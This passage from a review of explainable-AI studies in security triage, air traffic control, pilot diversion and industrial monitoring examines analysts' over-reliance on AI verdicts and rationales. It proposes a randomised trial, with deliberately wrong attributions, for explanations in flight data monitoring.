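Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The first had no help. The second saw the emails the agent considered malicious first in the queue, but was not told that an AI had sorted them. The third saw the same order, plus the agent's verdict and a short rationale. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

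The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue. When a malicious email was to be labeled harmless, Bono borrowed the rationale from a similar harmless email and made sure that no detail obviously conflicted with the malicious email's content. The table compares the group that saw verdicts and rationales with the group that had no help.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Called malicious, with verdict and rationale | Called malicious, without help |
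|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |

Analysts using the agent missed 46% of the malicious emails that it wrongly called harmless, while analysts working alone missed 17% of them, a statistically significant difference. The two groups did about equally badly on emails that the agent wrongly called malicious.

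The agent's help still improved accuracy overall. These rates imply that both groups found about 4.1 of the 5 malicious emails in the queue, but the assisted group wrongly flagged about 3 of the 20 harmless ones, while the unassisted group flagged 7. The assisted analysts were right about 83% of the time and the unassisted analysts about 68%. Analysts who simply copied the agent's verdicts would have been right 92% of the time.

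The improvement came from analysts moving their threshold towards the agent's verdict, which was usually right. They became little or no better at recognising when the agent was wrong, which a rationale is supposed to help them do. Among emails the agent called harmless, d′ was 1.34 without help and 1.18 with it. Among those it called malicious, d′ was 0.97 without help and 1.07 with it.

This comparison is limited because each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind. The verdict also always came with the rationale, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Bono estimates that only 17% of the main productivity gain came from analysts knowing about the agent and seeing its verdicts and rationales, and that the other 83% came from having them review only the emails it considered malicious.

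Bono recommends working that way permanently because analysts tend to agree with the agent's "harmless" verdicts anyway. FDM already works somewhat like this, since nobody routinely opens flights that no system has flagged. An airline should be more careful about adding a second program that marks some flags as "probably harmless" and explains why. The planted errors suggest that analysts would accept many of its mistakes, and a wrongly dismissed flight wouldn't prompt a complaint that revealed the mistake.

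A smaller experiment had a more encouraging result. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns which information analysts have found useful for similar alerts and suggests it for new ones. The assistant also uses SHAP to show the evidence for and against each type of attack, but deliberately gives no verdict. Thirteen people classified network events with and without the assistant. Their accuracy was 21.1% higher with it, and they took 24% less time.

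None of the 13 participants was a security analyst, so they had more to gain than an expert would from being told where to look. The assistant had also learned from simulated analysts. Participants received the suggestions and the SHAP evidence together, so the suggestions may account for most of the improvement. Still, the study measured an improvement in decisions, and the design left those decisions to the user.

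### Controllers who liked the heat map, or did not

The aviation experiments mostly study people working in real time. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 21 air traffic controllers, some experienced and others about to finish training. The controllers watched aircraft on course to come too close together, looked at a solution proposed by software and then drew their own.

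The simplest display, called the black box, showed only the proposed routes and instructions. A second display added a heat map of the alternatives the software had tried, with green where an aircraft could safely go and red where it would come into conflict. A third, the storyboard, showed the solution step by step and included an alternative.

Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Controllers found the black box significantly more acceptable than either display with explanations, and understood its solution better than the storyboard's. All 11 experienced controllers said they preferred the black box, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. Among the ten students, six preferred the black box, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

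*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) appears to cover the same 21 people, since the ages, sexes and jobs match, but it compares only the black box and the heat map. With the heat map, brain activity recorded from the scalp indicated a lower mental workload, and controllers were more willing to use the tool. Their opinion of the tool's effect on their work performance did not change.

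The two papers contradict each other on willingness to use the tool. Both measure it by combining the same two questionnaire items, one about wanting to use the tool in future and one about liking the interface. Hurter and colleagues found that the black box scored significantly higher than the heat map, while Cartocci and colleagues found the reverse. Until someone explains the difference, neither result is good evidence that controllers want heat maps.

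The lower workload is also ambiguous. Controllers may have worked less hard because the heat map made the solution easier to understand, or because it looked convincing and they checked it less. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how good the controllers' own solutions were, but both papers concentrate on ratings, brain signals and interviews.

In the interviews, controllers said that a proposal that differed from their own made them doubt themselves, and students mentioned this more often than experts. In triage, some doubt is useful if the software is right, but a junior FDM analyst who correctly considers a flight harmless may escalate it because the software listed five reasons to worry.

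### The airport that was filling up

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 professional pilots a scenario in which they were flying a simulated A320 to Hamburg when a power cut closed the airport. A support system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Hanover was a poor choice because many other aircraft would be diverting there too, but the system did not take traffic into account. The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only the information in its table.

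There were eight pilots in each of four groups. The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| A table of airports, no AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations when the emergency began | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints about nearby airports, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Hints during normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

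The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the true increase in risk could be very small or very large. The other two groups did not differ significantly from the first.

This test could not isolate the effect of explanations, because every AI recommendation came with colours. All three AI versions marked parts of the table yellow or red to show which criteria an airport barely met or failed. The colours did affect the pilots, though. Berlin, for example, was a good option, but the system marked its slightly wet runways in red. Pilots without AI noted the wet runways briefly or not at all. Many of those with AI found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe, and one admitted looking at Hanover because of it.

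An FDM attribution has the same weakness. For the imaginary flight, a display that highlights altitude and descent rate is accurate, but it draws attention to the recorded parameters and away from what air traffic control was doing. An analyst who sees only a score might be more likely to ask about air traffic control.

The AI did save time in some situations. After an engine failure, pilots in the three AI groups decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those without AI, though the smallest of these differences fell just short of statistical significance. In a medical emergency, pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than pilots without AI. They had to check a suggestion they were not prepared for. Pilots who had also used the hints beforehand were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, because the recommendation often confirmed a plan they had already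 made. This difference also fell just short of significance.

When asked what was unclear, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know what the system took into account, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. Only three wondered why it had recommended a particular airport, although most research on explanation addresses that kind of question. FDM analysts might make fewer mistakes with a plain list of the data the detector does not receive, starting with radio calls and traffic, than with a better ranking of the data it uses.

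### Operators who read importance as cause

Industrial control-room operators work with data much like a flight recording, with many sensor readings that change over time. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a dashboard with eight operators at a copper mine and six at a pulp mill. The dashboard forecast one key quantity at each site, using the same type of network that MITRE used to forecast approaches, and showed how important each sensor was to the forecast.

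Most operators did not understand the importance display at first glance. Those who knew less about AI commonly assumed that an important sensor would cause the predicted change. This confused operators at the pulp mill, who did not understand why the quantity being forecast was listed as important to its own forecast. Operators at the mine could not see why the day of the month was listed. The researchers concluded that feature importance alone was not enough.

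The display's one clear benefit was that it led operators to look at the most important sensors first. The ranking did not explain what was happening in the process. Operators still worked that out by comparing those sensors and drawing on their own knowledge, as they would have done anyway.

Five operators at a German power station were much more positive. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed them anomalies found by an autoencoder, with a chart of how much each signal had contributed. The operators rated this chart highest of all the explanations on the dashboard. They also liked a plot of the actual signal against the autoencoder's reconstruction, because their current screens do not directly compare a signal with its normal course.

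The difference may be that operators at the power station could check the answer in person. The control room uses the chart to decide where to send a colleague, who can go to the machine and listen to it, so they soon find out if the chart is wrong. An FDM analyst can check a sensor fault almost as easily, but no one can inspect an approach after it has been flown.

Operators in the power-station study saw a demonstration of the dashboard, then rated how helpful they found it in interviews of about 15 minutes. The study did not measure whether they diagnosed anomalies more accurately with the dashboard, and they never saw a wrong chart. A trial is still needed to measure accuracy, and the ratings are a good reason to include signal contributions in it.

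### When an explanation should help

The software calculates an attribution from a recording the analyst already has, so the attribution adds no new facts about the flight. It can only change what the analyst looks at and in what order, so a careful analyst can gain only time from it. Li's reviewers needed half an hour to work through 51 plots, and an explanation that showed which three mattered could save most of that time.

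Explanations help most when a sensor fault causes the flag. With one detection setting, Zhao and colleagues flagged 14 take-offs and found abnormal angle-of-attack values in three, possibly because of a sensor or recording fault. If the explanation lists angle of attack first, the analyst can open that chart at once, see that the value is physically implausible and close the flag as bad data. If a full review takes 13 minutes, as it did at Denver, and this check takes two, the analyst would save 33 minutes on those three flights, out of about three hours for all 14.

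This works because the analyst can check the explanation against what an aircraft can physically do, which is more reliable than the software. The analyst can also check whether two modes can be active together, or whether the procedures allow a flap setting. If the explanation is wrong in these cases, the analyst loses a minute or two opening the chart and finding nothing there.

Explanations help less when the highlighted item is real but its meaning depends on something outside the recording. Confirming a steep descent on a chart feels like checking the explanation, so the analyst can become more confident without learning more about the cause.

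Zhang, Feger and colleagues summarize earlier experiments on adding explanations to AI recommendations and call the results mixed. Explanations tend to produce blind trust, even among experts, though one study found that they can reduce over-reliance under certain conditions. Almost all of these experiments tested members of the public on simple, artificial tasks. Showing the model's confidence has improved reliance more consistently, but it helps only if the confidence figures are accurate, and an anomaly score is not a probability.

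Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the software's. Earlier studies found that this reduces over-reliance but that users dislike it, partly because they get no help while deciding. Pilots in the diversion study proposed it themselves. One compared it to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport so that the first officer will speak freely and "there is redundancy."

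A reasonable compromise for FDM would be to show the analyst the charts and the comparison with nominal flights, ask for a provisional decision, and then reveal the ranking. The software can record when the analyst changes the decision after seeing the ranking, so the airline will gradually learn whether those changes are improvements. Doing this for every flag would be tedious, so an airline might do it for one in five.

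### A trial for flight data

Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Forum 2026 Report* (2026) lists operational validation among the conditions for introducing AI safely into aviation. For explanations, a randomised trial with four displays could provide this validation. Analysts could open the full recording in every case.

| Display | What the software adds | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | The anomaly score | The starting point |
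| B | The score and bands from nominal flights | Whether a comparison is enough |
| C | The score and the five top-ranked parameters | Whether attribution helps |
| D | The score and five wrong parameters | Whether analysts notice a bad attribution |

Display D is the most informative. If decisions are better with C than with A, and no worse with D than with A, analysts are using good explanations and rejecting bad ones. If decisions are the same with C and D but trust is higher than with A, analysts are reassured by having an explanation, regardless of its content. If decisions are worse with D than with A, analysts are following the list without checking it. In that case, an airline would need to know how often its real attributions are wrong before showing them to anyone.

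The wrong parameters have to be plausible. Five chosen at random might include cabin temperature, which nobody would believe explained the flag. Following Bono's method, the researchers could take the list from another flagged flight on the same runway and check that nothing in it is obviously absurd.

The hardest part of the trial is making the answer key. Before the trial begins, experts have to decide which flights are significant, using weather data, radio recordings and crew accounts that the participants won't have. If they can't agree on a flight, researchers should leave it out of the main analysis. The set should include sensor faults, harmless but unusual flights, real safety events and some flights where the recording doesn't show what caused the anomaly. Researchers should report results for each type separately, because an explanation could well help with sensor faults but do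 harm when the cause is missing from the recording.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a procedure for studying security alert triage that would need few changes to work for flagged flights. Participants escalate or close each alert, can rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and aren't told whether they were right. The researchers record decision times, count wrong escalations and wrong closures, and weight these errors by how serious they are. They also compare confidence with accuracy, which would show whether explanations raise confidence without improving accuracy.

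That procedure shows everyone the same alerts with every display, in a different order each time. This would not work for flights, since an analyst who has spent 13 minutes on an approach will remember it. Each analyst should see a flight only once, with the displays rotated so that every flight appears equally often with each display. The software should also log which charts and explanations people open, because the Sandia analysts hardly used theirs. It should also ask for a one-sentence reason for each verdict, which would reveal whether a wrong parameter had influenced it.

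The trial would have to be fairly large. In the invented example, with 20 significant and 80 benign flights per condition, the standard error of the difference in d′ is about 0.5, more than three times the difference itself. If 24 analysts each judged 20 flights per display, eight of them significant, there would be 480 decisions per display. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in d′ of about 0.5 if all analysts were equally good. Because analysts differ in skill, the trial would need to be somewhat larger.

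At 13 minutes per flight, each analyst's 80 flights would take about 17 hours. Few airlines have 24 analysts, so several airlines would have to take part and agree on how to share flight data without identifying crews. Researchers could reduce the work by first using simulated analysts to discard poor rankings. They could also drop display B, but then they would not learn whether percentile bands, which are easier to produce and understand, work as well as attribution.

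Making 40% of the flights significant keeps the trial short, but participants will probably escalate more readily than they do at work, where significant flights are rarer. This should affect all four displays, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute rates. Because display D involves deception, participants should know in advance that some explanations may be faulty, as they would with any real system, and learn afterwards which ones were. All the flights should be cases that the airline has already dealt with.

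Even a well-run trial covers only the first few days of use. Bono's analysts were using the agent for the first time, and the controllers had little training with their displays. After a year of mostly sound explanations, an analyst may check them less. An airline could monitor this by adding two or three old flights with known answers to each month's list, including one with a wrong attribution, and counting how many of the wrong attributions analysts catch over time.
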